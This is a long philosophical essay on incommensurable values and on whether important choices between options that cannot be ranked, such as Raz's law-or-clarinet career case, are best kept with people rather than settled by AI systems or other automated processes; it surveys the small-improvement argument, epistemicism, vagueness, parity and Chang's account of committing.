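# Incommensurability as a reason to keep important practical decisions with humans

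## What the argument says and what it means that options cannot be ranked

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz described a person who could succeed either in law or as a clarinettist and has to choose between them. It seems wrong to call one of these careers better, but it also seems wrong to call them exactly equal. Philosophers call such options incommensurable, and Raz's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, is still a standard one. Decisions about where to live, whom to marry or whether to have children often look similar. Each option is better in some ways, and further thought doesn't show which is better overall.

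Incommensurability is an old topic in the theory of value, and it has gained a practical use now that computer systems advise people on many decisions and make some of them. Several philosophers argue that people should keep the final say over important choices between incommensurable options, because people shape their own tastes and characters by making such choices. On this view, a person loses something when a machine chooses for them, even if the choice is a good one. Every step of the argument depends on what it means for two options to have no ranking.

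### What "incommensurable" means

Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, counted six ideas that philosophers of value have attached to the word "incommensurability". One is that two values cannot both be fully realised, another is that a gain in one cannot make up for a loss in the other, and a third is that no common unit measures both. Raz's example fits a different sense, in which two options are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Elson, in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, calls the terminology "a minefield" and prefers the word "incommensurate", but uses it in this same sense.

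Each of these comparisons is made in some respect. Calling one stick greater than another makes no sense without specifying a respect, such as length or mass, and Chang argues that "better" works the same way. She calls this respect the covering consideration. Two careers can therefore be incommensurable as sources of purpose in life while one is clearly better for financial security. When people say that the lawyer's career and the clarinettist's are incommensurable, they usually mean with respect to everything that matters to the choice.

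Two options are equal when each is exactly as good as the other. Elson's example is a supermarket shelf of tins of beans that are identical except that some are dented. The undented tins tie for best, so a shopper can take any of them. Philosophers call it "picking" when someone selects one option over another without a reason to prefer it. Few people would choose between Raz's two careers this way, which is a first hint that the careers are not equal.

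"Incomparable" is a stronger term than "incommensurable". Two options are incomparable when no positive comparison holds between them. A positive comparison describes how the options relate, so "better than" is one and "not better than" is not. If "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only positive comparisons, then every incommensurable pair is also incomparable. Chang thinks there is a fourth, "on a par". If she is right, the two careers could be incommensurable and still comparable. She reserves the phrase "hard choice" for choices between options on a par. In a looser sense, a hard choice is any choice between incommensurable options, whether or not they are on a par.

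In decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, completeness is the axiom that, for any two options, an agent prefers the first, prefers the second, or is indifferent between them. If A ≽ B means that the agent likes A at least as much as B, then completeness requires A ≽ B or B ≽ A for every pair, and the agent is indifferent when both hold. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, compares this with weighing, where one object must be heavier than another, lighter, or the same weight.

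Completeness is about preferences, which can differ from judgments of value. Someone may firmly prefer the law while agreeing that it isn't the better career. But the axiom has a counterpart for value, which says that for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. To call two options incommensurable is to say that neither is at least as good as the other. Rabinowicz notes in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* that the value of such a pair can't be measured even on an ordinal scale, which ranks options without measuring the distances between them.

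### The small-improvement argument

The small-improvement argument, named by Chang, is meant to show that some options cannot be ranked, by ruling out the possibility that two careers are equal when a person can't say which is better. Applied to Raz's case, it goes as follows.

1. The legal career (A) is neither better nor worse than the musical career (B).
2. Now take a slightly better legal career (A+), which is like A in every way except that it pays a little more. A+ is better than A.
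3. A+ is not better than B. A small rise in a lawyer's pay does not make the law a better career than music.
4. Suppose A and B were equally good. Then anything better than A would also be better than B, and so A+ would be better than B.
5. That contradicts step 3, so A and B are not equally good.
6. By step 1 neither is better. So A is not better than B, not worse than B, and not equally good.

The argument depends mainly on step 4. If the two careers were equally good, a small rise in pay for one would make it the better choice, and it doesn't seem to. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, uses a choice between music and accountancy, and adds $500 a year to the accountant's pay. The extra money makes the accounting job better than it was. But accountancy was already ahead on financial security, so a slightly larger lead there need not change how it compares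 with music overall.

If the first three steps are true, no single number for each career can record how good it is. Suppose someone gives each career a number, with higher numbers for better careers. If A's number is above or below B's, step 1 is false. If the numbers are the same, A+ must score above A and therefore above B, so step 3 is false.

The argument about value goes back to Raz, Derek Parfit and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong in the 1980s, but a version about preferences is older. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. This history matters a little because Savage and Luce belong to the tradition that made completeness a standard assumption.

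If its premises are true, the argument shows only that the options are not equal. Step 1, that neither is better, is a judgment about the case, and so is step 3. Some philosophers doubt these judgments because one career may be better without our knowing it, or because "better" may be too vague to give a definite verdict. If some small improvement did make the law the better choice, that would not prove that the careers had been equal beforehand, since they might have been incommensurable but close to the point where the law becomes better.

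A large enough improvement to one option usually does make it clearly better. Kozlovski allows that a highly paid musical post could be clearly better than an ordinary accounting job, and that an accounting job of ten hours a week could be clearly better than an ordinary musical one. Between these cases, the options are incommensurable. How wide that range is depends on the options, and the term "small improvement" can mislead by suggesting that it must be narrow. Grant (2014), in *Judging Without Scales*, a thesis on judicial reasoning, argues that even a large improvement to one option may fail to make it the uniquely correct one. If the lawyer's salary could double without settling Raz's question, the two careers are not nearly equal, and it would be a mistake to treat the choice as too close to matter.

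### Missing units and conflicting values

Two reasons people give for incommensurability don't establish it: nobody can put a number on the value of music, and music and money are different kinds of thing.

The oldest meaning of "incommensurability" is the lack of a common unit. Greek mathematicians found that no unit goes a whole number of times into both the side of a square and its diagonal. If the side is 1, the diagonal is √2, which is not a ratio of whole numbers. But as the 2007 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* points out, the diagonal is longer than the side. Two lengths can therefore be ranked even when they have no common unit.

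Values, too, can be ranked without a common unit of measurement. Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, describes someone deciding whether to spend an annual bonus on a new car or give it to Oxfam. There may be no unit that measures both options, but giving the money away may still be morally better. Goodman compares watching television with falling in love. No one has a unit of enjoyment that covers both, yet hardly anyone would struggle to choose between them.

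Chang, Goodman and the older encyclopedia entry use "incommensurable" only for this lack of a common unit, whereas the current entry uses it for options that have no ranking. This difference can cause confusion. When Goodman writes that incommensurability is not what makes a choice hard, he means that the lack of a common unit is not what makes it hard. He agrees that in a hard choice neither option is better and the two are not equal, which makes them incommensurable in the sense that fits Raz's example.

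A conflict of values is not enough either. Chang discusses this in her *Introduction* to a 1997 volume of essays on the subject. Suppose someone thinks that Mozart and Michelangelo cannot be compared for creativity because music and visual art are too unlike. Chang responds with Talentlessi, a very bad painter she invented. If the difference between the arts blocked comparison, Mozart could not be compared with Talentlessi either. But Mozart is plainly the more creative of those two. So if anything keeps Mozart and Michelangelo from being ranked, it can't be just the difference between their arts.

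She gives a similar reply to people who infer that options are incomparable because each is better in some respect. The train may be more relaxing than the car in one respect, because a passenger doesn't have to deal with traffic, and the car may be more relaxing in another, because it is reliable. But if the tracks are rickety and the trains never run on time, the car is more relaxing overall. To return to Raz's example, a career that the person would hate at a failing law firm is worse than a secure place in a good orchestra, even though each has merits that the other lacks.

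Regret is also a poor guide to whether options can be ranked. According to the encyclopedia, James Griffin remarked that what people take for incommensurability is often irreplaceability, meaning that one option offers something the other can't replace. A person who clearly prefers vanilla, and takes two scoops of it over one scoop of chocolate, can still regret going without the chocolate.

A case for incommensurability therefore has to be made choice by choice, by asking whether one option is better overall and then whether a small improvement would settle the matter. Goodman cautions that a big decision, such as marrying the person one loves, need not be a hard one. Choosing between Italy and Ethiopia for a holiday may be hard in the relevant sense, even though it has little effect on the person's life.

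### The argument in five premises

Decision authority is the standing to settle a matter rather than only advise on it. An automated process is any procedure that settles a decision without a person choosing the outcome, such as a fixed rule, a lottery or an AI system. Chang's *Human in the Loop!* illustrates the difference between advice and authority with an imagined career app, which reports what percentage of people with a psychological profile similar to the user's succeeded as lawyers and what percentage as graphic designers. As long as the user can follow or ignore the figures, the app informs the choice and she makes it. If the app enrolled her in law school by itself, it would have taken over the decision.

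With these terms in place, the argument runs:

1. Some important practical decisions are between incommensurable options.
2. In these decisions the reasons leave more than one option permissible, and the person's own choosing settles the matter.
3. By settling such choices people form their tastes and characters.
4. Autonomy includes forming these for oneself.
5. If an automated process decides, the person loses this.

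Conclusion: people have a reason, which other considerations can outweigh, to keep decision authority over important decisions between incommensurable options.

Premise 1 describes what the options are like and applies only to important decisions. That restriction needs some defence, because Kozlovski rejects the idea that people should keep the high-stakes decisions and hand over the rest. He notes that people already let AI systems trade shares and drive cars, where the stakes are high, and concludes that what matters is the structure of the choice. The structure does seem to determine which choices are incommensurable, but importance bears on the reason for keeping them with humans. A choice between two holidays may have the right structure and still leave the traveller much the same person. So if choosing is valuable because of self-formation, the reason to keep a choice should be stronger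 when the choice shapes the person more.

The first half of premise 2 describes a familiar situation. Elson imagines a nosy neighbour who asks why someone ordered a takeaway instead of cooking. The person can reasonably answer that cooking would have been healthier but the takeaway was more convenient. It would have been just as reasonable to cook and cite health. The second half, that the person's own choosing settles the matter, is close to a view of Raz's that Elson discusses. On that view, reason commonly leaves several options that are rationally eligible, meaning that choosing any of them would not go against the person's reasons, and the will then selects among them. Chang instead holds that a person can commit to one option and thereby create a reason for it. Premise 2 is worded to fit either account.

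Premise 3 is about what choosing does to the chooser, and it can be understood in two ways. On the first, the choice itself changes him. When Kozlovski's musician chooses music, he commits himself to putting artistic pleasure ahead of financial security, which he had left open until then. On the second, the change comes gradually from living with the choice. Suppose that Raz's clarinettist spends the next ten years in rehearsal rooms, comes to care a great deal about phrasing, and can no longer imagine caring about contracts. Her choice led to those years, but much of the change came from what she did during them. Kozlovski's claim depends on a theory of what it is to commit oneself. The second claim is partly psychological, so evidence about how choices affect later preferences bears on it directly. It also raises a doubt that Kozlovski's version avoids, because a person whom somebody else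 had placed in the orchestra would spend the same ten years in rehearsal and might change in the same way.

Premise 4 states an ideal of personal autonomy that comes mainly from Raz. Polanowska-Sygulska (2025), writing in Polish, describes Raz's ideal as people creating their own lives through choices among many valuable options. She also asks whether Raz would still stress the rational element in that ideal as much as he did, and whether he would still think the ideal particularly suited to the industrial age. Premise 4 applies the ideal to a person's tastes and character, so that an autonomous person has played some part in forming the tastes they act on.

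According to the argument, the loss lies in how the choice is made, so premise 5 does not depend on the quality of the outcome. The automated process may choose the clarinet, and the clarinet may be an excellent choice, since it was permissible under premise 2. Nothing in the premises is therefore specific to AI. A lottery that assigned careers would cause the same loss, and presumably so would a parent who assigned them.

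The argument gives people a reason to decide for themselves, but other reasons can outweigh it, such as the strain of choosing or the needs of other people. Many decisions also fall outside the argument. Where one option is better than the rest, premise 2 does not apply, and Kozlovski says that if there were a correct answer as to which job is ideal for someone, it would be absurd to ignore it simply because the decision was personal. Where options are exactly equal, as with the tins of beans, the argument gives people no reason to make the choice themselves.

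### Who has advanced it, and what it should be kept apart from

Kozlovski states the argument most plainly. He grants that an algorithm that told people what to do in hard choices would be easy to write, but objects that people who used it would give up "the power to actively shape our own personal rational identity". He also applies the point to a company deciding between teamwork and individual efficiency, and to a society deciding whether to favour the worst off. The five premises concern a person's own tastes and character, so they do not obviously support that extension.

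Goodman argues that when several conceptions of fairness are on a par, only people, as moral agents, can commit themselves to one, and that an AI system can then apply it. Chang wants machines to recognise hard choices, with people in the loop of the machine's processing, but she opposes a general ban on machines that decide in people's place. She writes that such machines already exist and will keep spreading. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) applies her idea to the groups with a stake in how an AI system is designed, rather than to a single chooser, and treats the resolution of hard choices among them as political.

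Some of these authors also make claims about what machines can do, which are separate from claims about what machines should do. Goodman's abstract combines the two when it refers to choices that AI "cannot, and should not, resolve". Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that fully autonomous robots cannot exercise the normative powers that Chang thinks people use in hard choices, which are powers to create reasons by an act of will. McCay, introducing his article *Apples and Oranges* (2025), makes the more practical claim that incommensurability may limit how well AI performs tasks such as legal work and so slow down their automation.

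The five premises do not require any of this. Suppose engineers built a machine that could do everything a person does in a hard choice, including committing itself. If it chose Raz's career for him, the reason to object would be as strong as before, since he would still not have chosen. Even if no machine can ever commit itself to anything, that alone doesn't show that people lose out by letting one choose for them. Someone might happily leave a choice to a coin, which has no will.

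Other well-known reasons for wanting a person to decide can also hold or fail independently of this argument. One is accuracy, which is a reason to let people decide only if they make fewer mistakes than machines. Goodman accepts that AI predictions outperform human judgement in many cases, and that people should hand over many decisions for that reason. But accuracy requires a right answer. In Raz's example, a chooser can go wrong by overlooking a fact or by taking a third career that is worse than both law and music, but once those mistakes are avoided, neither a person nor a machine can choose more accurately between the two.

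Accountability is another. When a decision harms someone, a person should have to answer for it. An official who signs whatever a system produces can be that person without having settled anything in the sense of premise 2. And someone choosing their own career mostly has nobody to answer to, so accountability gives little support in the case that the argument from self-formation fits best.

Arguments from explanation are closer to the argument from incommensurability, because they also appeal to autonomy. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025), which deals with machine-learning decision systems, argues that transparency supports autonomy because it builds trust and helps people make informed decisions. But if an automated process assigned someone to the clarinet and explained exactly how it reached that result, that person would be well informed about the choice without having made it.

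Finally, some people object to automated judgment on behalf of the person judged. A job applicant whose CV was ranked by a program may feel that she was owed a human reader. Her complaint is about how others treat her, whereas the five premises concern what happens to the person who makes the decision. In Raz's example, the chooser also lives with the result. In hiring, the employer may gain in character by agonising over two candidates, but the applicant lives with the result.

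## Whether the difficulty is more than ignorance or vagueness

The main evidence for premise 1, that some important decisions are between incommensurable options, is that people who think carefully about two careers judge that neither is better, but they could be wrong. If Raz's example has a hidden right answer, a well-informed machine might find it, and a person who insisted on choosing for himself might be more likely to get it wrong.

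### Not knowing which option is better

Epistemicists think that hard choices are hard only because people don't know enough. Forrester (2022) argues in *Epistemicism and Commensurability* that for any two good things, either one is better or they are exactly equal, whether or not anyone can tell. In Raz's example, then, law may have been slightly better than music all along. The small-improvement argument does little to undermine this view, because someone who can't tell which career is better before a small pay rise usually can't tell afterwards either.

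One of Forrester's arguments is that epistemicists posit less unexplained structure in value than their opponents do. A possible illustration is a row of legal careers, ordered from dreadful to superb, each compared with the same musical career. The musical career is better than the legal careers at the bottom and worse than those at the top. An epistemicist needs only one turning point in between. Anyone who believes in incommensurability seems to need two, one where music stops being better and another where law starts being better, and has to explain why each falls where it does.

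This is an advantage, though perhaps a small one, because a single turning point is odd too. It implies that law becomes the better career at some exact salary, but not at a few dollars less, and that people may never be able to find out what that salary is.

Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, looks for a hard choice that leaves no room for ignorance. Someone tastes rocky road ice cream and mango sorbet, and all that matters is which tastes better to her right now. She has what Chang calls first-personal authority over this, meaning roughly that her own judgment normally settles it. She judges that neither tastes better. She then adds marshmallows to the rocky road, which makes it tastier, but still not tastier than the sorbet. So the two desserts were not equally tasty to begin with, and there seems to be nothing left for her to find out.

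An epistemicist could reply that her authority doesn't extend to very fine differences. It can be hard to tell whether a low hum is louder than a high whistle, even when we hear both, and two very different flavours may be hard to compare for the same reason. But this implies that one dessert could taste better to her without her being able to tell, which is harder to believe than that one career could be better without her knowing it.

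Even if the dessert case succeeds, it shows little about careers. Chang accepts that people lack this kind of authority over most important choices, which usually affect other people's well-being as well as their own. For these she relies on "practical certainty", meaning enough confidence for the decision at hand. A person walking to the bus stop may be sure enough that she turned off the kitchen lights not to go back and check. She might need to be surer about the gas stove, where more is at stake. Chang thinks people can in principle reach practical certainty about everything relevant to a career choice. If they couldn't, she argues, they might as well toss a coin instead of agonising.

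That last step looks weak. A doctor who can never be certain of a diagnosis still does better by examining the patient than by tossing a coin, and deliberating about a career could likewise improve the odds of choosing well. Chang herself says her grounds for doubting the ignorance view are not conclusive.

It also matters what the chooser is ignorant of. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. Wang thinks the choice would still be hard even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much better off his mother would be if he stayed. An epistemicist can agree, and say that the student would know these facts but not how the two options compare in value. *Parity versus Ignorance*, which defends epistemicism, describes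 the epistemicist's chooser as "irresolvably ignorant" about this comparison.

If epistemicism is true, then premise 1 is false and the argument for keeping such choices with people has no cases to apply to. It doesn't follow that a machine could make the choices correctly. Better forecasts of income or job satisfaction would remove ignorance about facts, but it is unclear what evidence would teach a machine how a career in music compares in value with one in law. If engineers trained it on people's judgments, it would be learning from people who don't know the answer. Pooling many judgments might help, as it does when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, but there is no equivalent of a scale for checking the machine's answer about the careers.

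Wang describes epistemicism as a minority position. Its unpopularity is only weak evidence against it, since philosophers in this debate have mentioned the view far more often than they have argued about it.

### Vagueness in the word "better"

Some men are clearly bald, some clearly aren't, and for others it is neither true nor false that they are bald. Counting their hairs doesn't settle the matter, because the word "bald" has no exact boundary. John Broome thinks that "better than" is vague in the same way. On his view, it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better than the musical one. This differs from saying that it is definitely not better. Elson, who also favours the vagueness view, illustrates the difference with a woman who is "not determinately tall", and so may be a borderline case, and one who is "determinately not tall".

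Broome's best-known argument uses a row of legal careers like the one above. As the older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes it, he asks about the middle zone, where law is not clearly better than music or clearly worse. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Suppose that for every career in this zone it is false that law is better and false that music is better.
2. The zone has a blurred upper edge, because "better than" is vague. So for some careers at the edge, it is neither true nor false that they are better than music.
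3. These careers are better than the ones in the zone, so it is also false that music is better than they are.
4. Broome's "collapsing principle" holds that if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then it is true that x is better than y.
5. It follows that the careers at the edge are better than music, which contradicts step 2.

Broome concludes that there is no such zone, and that the whole range between the clearly worse and the clearly better legal careers is vague.

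Most of the dispute is about step 4. Broome intends the principle to cover comparatives in general, but it seems to fail for some of them. Suppose two men have the same number of hairs on their scalps, except that one has an extra hair just where his scalp shades into his forehead. It is false that the other man has more hairs on his scalp. Whether the man with the extra hair has more is borderline, because it depends on whether that hair counts as on his scalp. The collapsing principle implies that he has more, which seems wrong. The encyclopedia cites published counterexamples by Erik Carlson, Elson and Johan Gustafsson. It also cites attempts to defend the principle or something like it.

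Supporters of the vagueness view have an argument that doesn't need the principle. Everyone already accepts that many words are vague, so if vagueness can explain hard choices, there is no need to believe in anything more mysterious. One reply is that people often settle borderline cases by stipulation and lose nothing. A barber who gives bald men a discount can decide for himself who counts as bald. But few people would feel free to settle a choice of career by stipulating what "better" means. Broome, who holds that a zone of vagueness can be wide and matter a great deal, could answer that the barber's case is simply trivial.

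Even with complete information about how both careers would go, a machine could still have no fact to report about which is better. It could consistently apply a more precise meaning of "better", but someone would have to choose that meaning.

If Broome is right, premise 1 needs rewording to say that neither career is determinately better, since it would no longer be true that neither is better. Premise 2 also becomes less secure, because if it is indeterminate which career is better, it may also be indeterminate which one the person is justified in choosing. Elson thinks that hard choices tell us very little about human agency if the vagueness view is correct.

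### Options on a par

Chang attributes hard choices to parity, her fourth relation. Her later paper *Hard Choices* (2017) rejects ignorance as an explanation, as well as the idea that the options can't be compared at all.

Her main argument for parity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Chaining Argument, again uses Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, in which each is slightly less creative than the one before and the last is plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. Chang thinks that a small difference along one dimension can't make two very different artists incomparable if they were comparable before. So Mozart must be comparable with the next sculptor up, and the next, all the way to Michelangelo. Since Mozart is neither more creative than Michelangelo, nor less, nor exactly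 as creative, they must be comparable in some further way.

However, this argument looks a lot like the old puzzle of the heap. Taking one grain of sand from a heap always seems to leave a heap, yet anyone who keeps taking grains ends up with no heap. If "comparable" is vague, a series of harmless-looking steps could likewise lead from a clear case of comparability to a case that isn't one. The argument therefore gives some support to parity, but it won't persuade someone who already thinks the difficulty is just vagueness. The dessert case is evidence against ignorance as the explanation, but it doesn't settle this dispute, because the desserts could still be on a par, incomparable or vaguely related.

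Chang also gives a more practical reason to think the options must be comparable. She holds that a choice is justified only if some comparison between the options justifies it. If the two careers were incomparable, no choice between them could be justified, and it would be hard to explain what people were doing when they deliberated about it. Raz rejects her premise. He holds that a choice can be justified as long as the chosen option is not worse than the others, so people could still justifiably choose between incomparable careers.

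Derek Parfit had a similar idea, but he described it as imprecision rather than a fourth relation. He imagined judges comparing a poet and a novelist for a literary prize. Neither writer is worse, and a slightly better poet would still not clearly beat the novelist. According to the encyclopedia, Parfit thought this imprecision would remain even for someone who knew all the facts.

If law and music are on a par, even an all-knowing machine would have no further comparison between them to discover. It could recommend one of them, but not as the better option.

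### More than one permissible preference

Wlodek Rabinowicz defines value relations by the preferences a person may rationally have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his account holds that one option is better than another when people are rationally required to prefer it, and that two options are on a par when people may rationally prefer either.

A case with only two permissible orderings can reproduce the small-improvement argument. One person cares most about artistic work and ranks music first, then the better-paid legal career, then the ordinary legal career. Another cares most about security and ranks the better-paid legal career first, then the ordinary one, then music. Both prefer more pay for the same legal work, so the better-paid legal career is better than the ordinary one. But they disagree about whether music is better than the legal careers, and neither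 is making a mistake, so music is on a par with both.

Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz use the same idea to measure how commensurable two goods are, by the proportion of permissible orderings that rank them the same way. If 95 out of 100 permissible orderings put music first, music is close to being better, which it isn't if they split evenly. A choice that nearly has a right answer seems different from one that is nowhere near having one, and the other accounts need further detail to capture this difference.

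Rabinowicz's account allows 15 relations between two options, although he accepts that some may never occur. Gustafsson questions the account, and argues that if Chang is right about a fourth value relation, the same reasoning should lead us to accept a fourth preference relation. Also, if what makes an ordering permissible is that neither option is better, Rabinowicz's account describes incommensurability without explaining it.

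Tenenbaum (2024), in *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, thinks any plausible theory of incommensurability will have difficulty explaining why a choice should be hard if a person may choose any option that isn't worse than another. Someone choosing between a lemon tart and an eclair can easily take either, but someone choosing between careers may agonise for months despite having the same permission. Rabinowicz's account specifies which preferences are permissible for each of them, but it doesn't explain why the person choosing between careers finds it so difficult to settle on a preference.

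On this account, more information wouldn't remove the difficulty, because two people can know all the same facts and still have different permissible preferences. But a machine may have more information to use than it would if the only question were which option is better. If the person already prefers music, the machine could learn this and choose accordingly. If he hasn't yet formed a preference, the machine has none to learn, and even if it stored both orderings, it would still need some way to select one.

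### Money values and health scores

One might object that institutions already compare goods of this kind. Governments put a money value on preventing a death when they decide which roads to make safer. Health economists use quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in full health as 1 and a year in poor health as less than 1. If officials can rank a road scheme against a cancer drug, it may seem odd to say that such things can't be ranked.

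Boot (2017) quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who doubted that any scale could measure how much rival policies contribute to the common good when they involve very different goods. Officials do have such scales, so Hart's doubt must be about whether the scales are correct. People can adopt a scale because they need an answer, without believing that it measures how good the options are.

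Wang gives an example from self-driving cars. The planning software scores each possible path by combining safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use into a single number. Engineers choose the weights that make the car drive reliably in test scenarios. Wang notes that nobody claims the weights are a defensible ethical judgment about how to distribute risk.

In another of Wang's examples, Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues used historical US records to simulate hundreds of policies for how far a donated liver should travel. One policy ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. This formula can rank every patient, but only because people have already decided how much distance should matter. A smaller penalty would help very sick patients who live far away, but organs would travel farther. The researchers could rule out policies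 that did worse on one measure without doing better on another, but they left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

Economists base good scales on the choices people actually make, such as how much extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs. This doesn't show that the scales aren't arbitrary, because a choice doesn't reveal whether one option was better for the person, the two were equal, or neither was true. In an example that Wang takes from economics, a shopper buys three apples and four oranges when she could have had five apples and two oranges for the same money. Economists infer that she prefers what she bought. That inference assumes completeness, which means that either one bundle is better for her or the two are equal. She could have made the same purchase even if neither was true.

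Some people also refuse to use such a scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Raz's example of a person who is offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would find this insulting, and Raz thinks refusing to put a price on companionship is part of what it takes to have that kind of relationship. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on social conventions. A society with different ideas about marriage might see nothing wrong with the offer.

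So an adopted scale is only weak evidence against premise 1, though it isn't evidence for the premise. If epistemicists are right, one of the possible distance penalties may be correct, and the policymakers may have chosen it by luck.

### What experiments can and can't separate

Completeness is an assumption about preferences, so an experiment may seem able to test it directly. Suppose researchers offer people a choice between a concert ticket and a restaurant voucher, and let them pay a small fee to postpone it. Someone who is indifferent between the prizes has no reason to pay. If the researchers then add a dollar to one prize, an indifferent person should take that prize, while someone who still hesitates fits the pattern of the small-improvement argument.

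Ignorance could produce the same behaviour. Someone who doesn't know whether she would enjoy the concert may pay for time to find out who is playing, and an extra dollar won't give her that information. Others may ignore the dollar because it is too small to matter to them. A larger bonus would be harder to ignore, but it might also make one prize clearly better.

Letting people try both options first, roughly as in Chang's dessert case, would reduce their ignorance. Researchers could do this with desserts, but not with twenty years as a lawyer and twenty as a clarinettist. Even with desserts, the results wouldn't show whether the options were on a par or it was vague which one the person preferred.

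Questionnaires have a different limitation. Researchers could ask people whether two careers are equally good, neither is better, or they can't tell which is better. The answers could show that people distinguish hard choices from ties, which would support philosophers' descriptions of these cases. But an epistemicist would also expect many people to answer "neither is better", and would say that they were mistaken.

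How researchers classify the results also depends partly on what they already believe. Wang points out that some economists treat incomplete preferences as a form of "bounded rationality", a term that suggests a flaw or a lack of information. Someone who thinks the options really are incommensurable would see the same hesitation as reasonable.

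## What settles a choice when the reasons do not

Most philosophers would accept the first half of premise 2, that someone may reasonably take either of two incommensurable careers. The second half, that the person's own choosing settles the matter, is less secure, because a coin toss would settle it too. Anyone defending the premise therefore has to explain what people do in choosing that a coin toss leaves out.

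In 1977 Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking, which is what a shopper does when taking one of several identical tins of beans. As Chang explains the distinction, someone who chooses an option has more reason to take it than any of the others. By this definition, nobody can choose between incommensurable careers using only the original reasons. Yet people who agonise over a career don't seem to be picking either, and Raz and Chang give different explanations of what they do instead.

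### Raz on the will

In *Incommensurability and agency*, Raz (1999) contrasts two conceptions of human action. On the rationalist conception, people normally do what they think the strongest reasons support. On the classical conception, which Raz accepts, they normally do one of several things they consider eligible. He concludes that reasons alone can't explain what people want.

Raz's argument starts from what he calls the Basic Belief, that most of the time people have several options that it would be reasonable to take and also reasonable to pass up. This couldn't be true if one option nearly always had the strongest reasons behind it. Exact ties are too rare to explain it, so Raz infers that options are often incommensurable. Someone might object that desires settle the choice, because a person who wants to play music has more reason to become a musician. As Elson reconstructs the argument,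 Raz replies that desires don't provide reasons, and that a person's reason to play music comes from whatever is good about playing it.

Raz's example is a choice between a banana and a pear. If the reasons for them are incomparable, both are eligible, and we take the one we want. But he adds that if we want the banana, it would be irrational to take the pear. Chang finds this puzzling, since the pear was supposed to be eligible. Raz could mean that wanting the banana adds a reason to take it, but that is hard to reconcile with his view that desires aren't reasons. Chang thinks he probably means that wanting the banana is like intending to take it, so someone who has settled on the banana and then takes the pear for no reason is going against her own decision.

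On the second interpretation, the will settles the choice without adding any reason. *Beyond rationalism*, a paper on how reasons explain action, describes Raz as accepting an unwelcome consequence, that a person's view of her reasons typically doesn't fully explain why she did one thing and not another. Floyd, in *Raz on practical reason and political morality*, lists what Raz mentions as completing the explanation, including taste, character and "chemistry". So the clarinettist can say what is good about music, but if someone asks why she didn't choose the law, which is also good, she may only be able to say that music appealed to her more.

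Floyd also describes how reasons can build up after a choice. Raz thinks that adopting a long-term goal, such as having a good career, gives people new reasons, which grow stronger as they put more time and effort into it. After ten years in an orchestra, the clarinettist may therefore have more reason to stay in music than to retrain as a lawyer, even though she originally had no more reason to choose music than law.

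Raz's account supports premise 2, but it gives the will a rather small role. Chang objects that it treats incomparable options much like equal ones, since in both cases all the options are eligible and people do what they want. If so, the will plays no greater role in choosing between the two careers than in choosing between the tins of beans. According to *Charity or char*, a Times Higher Education review of Raz's work, he thinks that people own their actions by being responsive to reasons. But reasons don't explain the last step in a hard choice, so it is unclear what makes that step the person's own. Raz could say that the person stayed within the limits set by their reasons, but a coin toss between two eligible careers would do that too.

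### Chang on committing and drifting

Chang gives the will a larger role. In *Hard Choices* she distinguishes "given" reasons, which come from facts that don't depend on the person's will, such as the fact that lawyers earn more, from "will-based" reasons, which come from the will itself. When the given reasons are on a par, a person can commit herself to some feature of one option, and the commitment makes that feature a new reason for her.

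Chang's example is someone choosing between philosophy and law. Philosophy's intellectual excitement is already a given reason to pursue it. If the person commits herself to that excitement, it also becomes a will-based reason, and she may now have most reason, all things considered, to become a philosopher. Someone else with the same information could commit himself to financial security and have most reason to become a lawyer. Chang argues that the same fact can be two reasons if it has two sources. This is her answer to the objection that she counts the excitement twice, a charge she makes against one version of Raz's view.

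People can also drift instead of committing, which means intentionally taking an option without putting their will behind any feature of it. Someone might drift into law because it is the easiest path or will please her parents. Chang (2015) gives herself as an example in *Featured Philosopher*. She feared ending up an unemployed philosopher, so she took the safest option and became a lawyer, then found that law didn't suit her and went back to philosophy.

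Drifting and committing can be hard to tell apart. Suppose one law student has committed herself to financial security, and another has drifted into law because it is safe. Both might give the same explanation to a friend, and perhaps to themselves. According to Chang, only the first student stands behind financial security as a reason, but Chang says little about how either student could tell which she had done.

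If Chang's account is correct, premise 2 is true in a stronger sense than on Raz's. A person who commits to an option makes it better supported for her than the alternatives, which a coin toss can't do. But Chang regards drifting as rational too, because someone who drifts doesn't go against her given reasons. So the account shows that people can do something special in a hard choice, but not that they ought to.

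### Can a person create a reason at will?

Many philosophers doubt that anyone can create a reason just by willing it. Elson compares willing a reason with making a promise. If he promises to give someone £10, he acquires a reason to hand it over, but only because the promise changes the facts. Chang makes the more radical claim that a person's will can change how much a fact counts even when the facts stay the same.

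One version of the worry is that people could give themselves reasons to do terrible things. Chang answers that the given reasons rule out acts such as murder, and that a will-based reason can only help to decide between the options they leave open. Elson accepts that this deals with murder, but points out that it won't reassure someone who objects to our creating any reasons by will.

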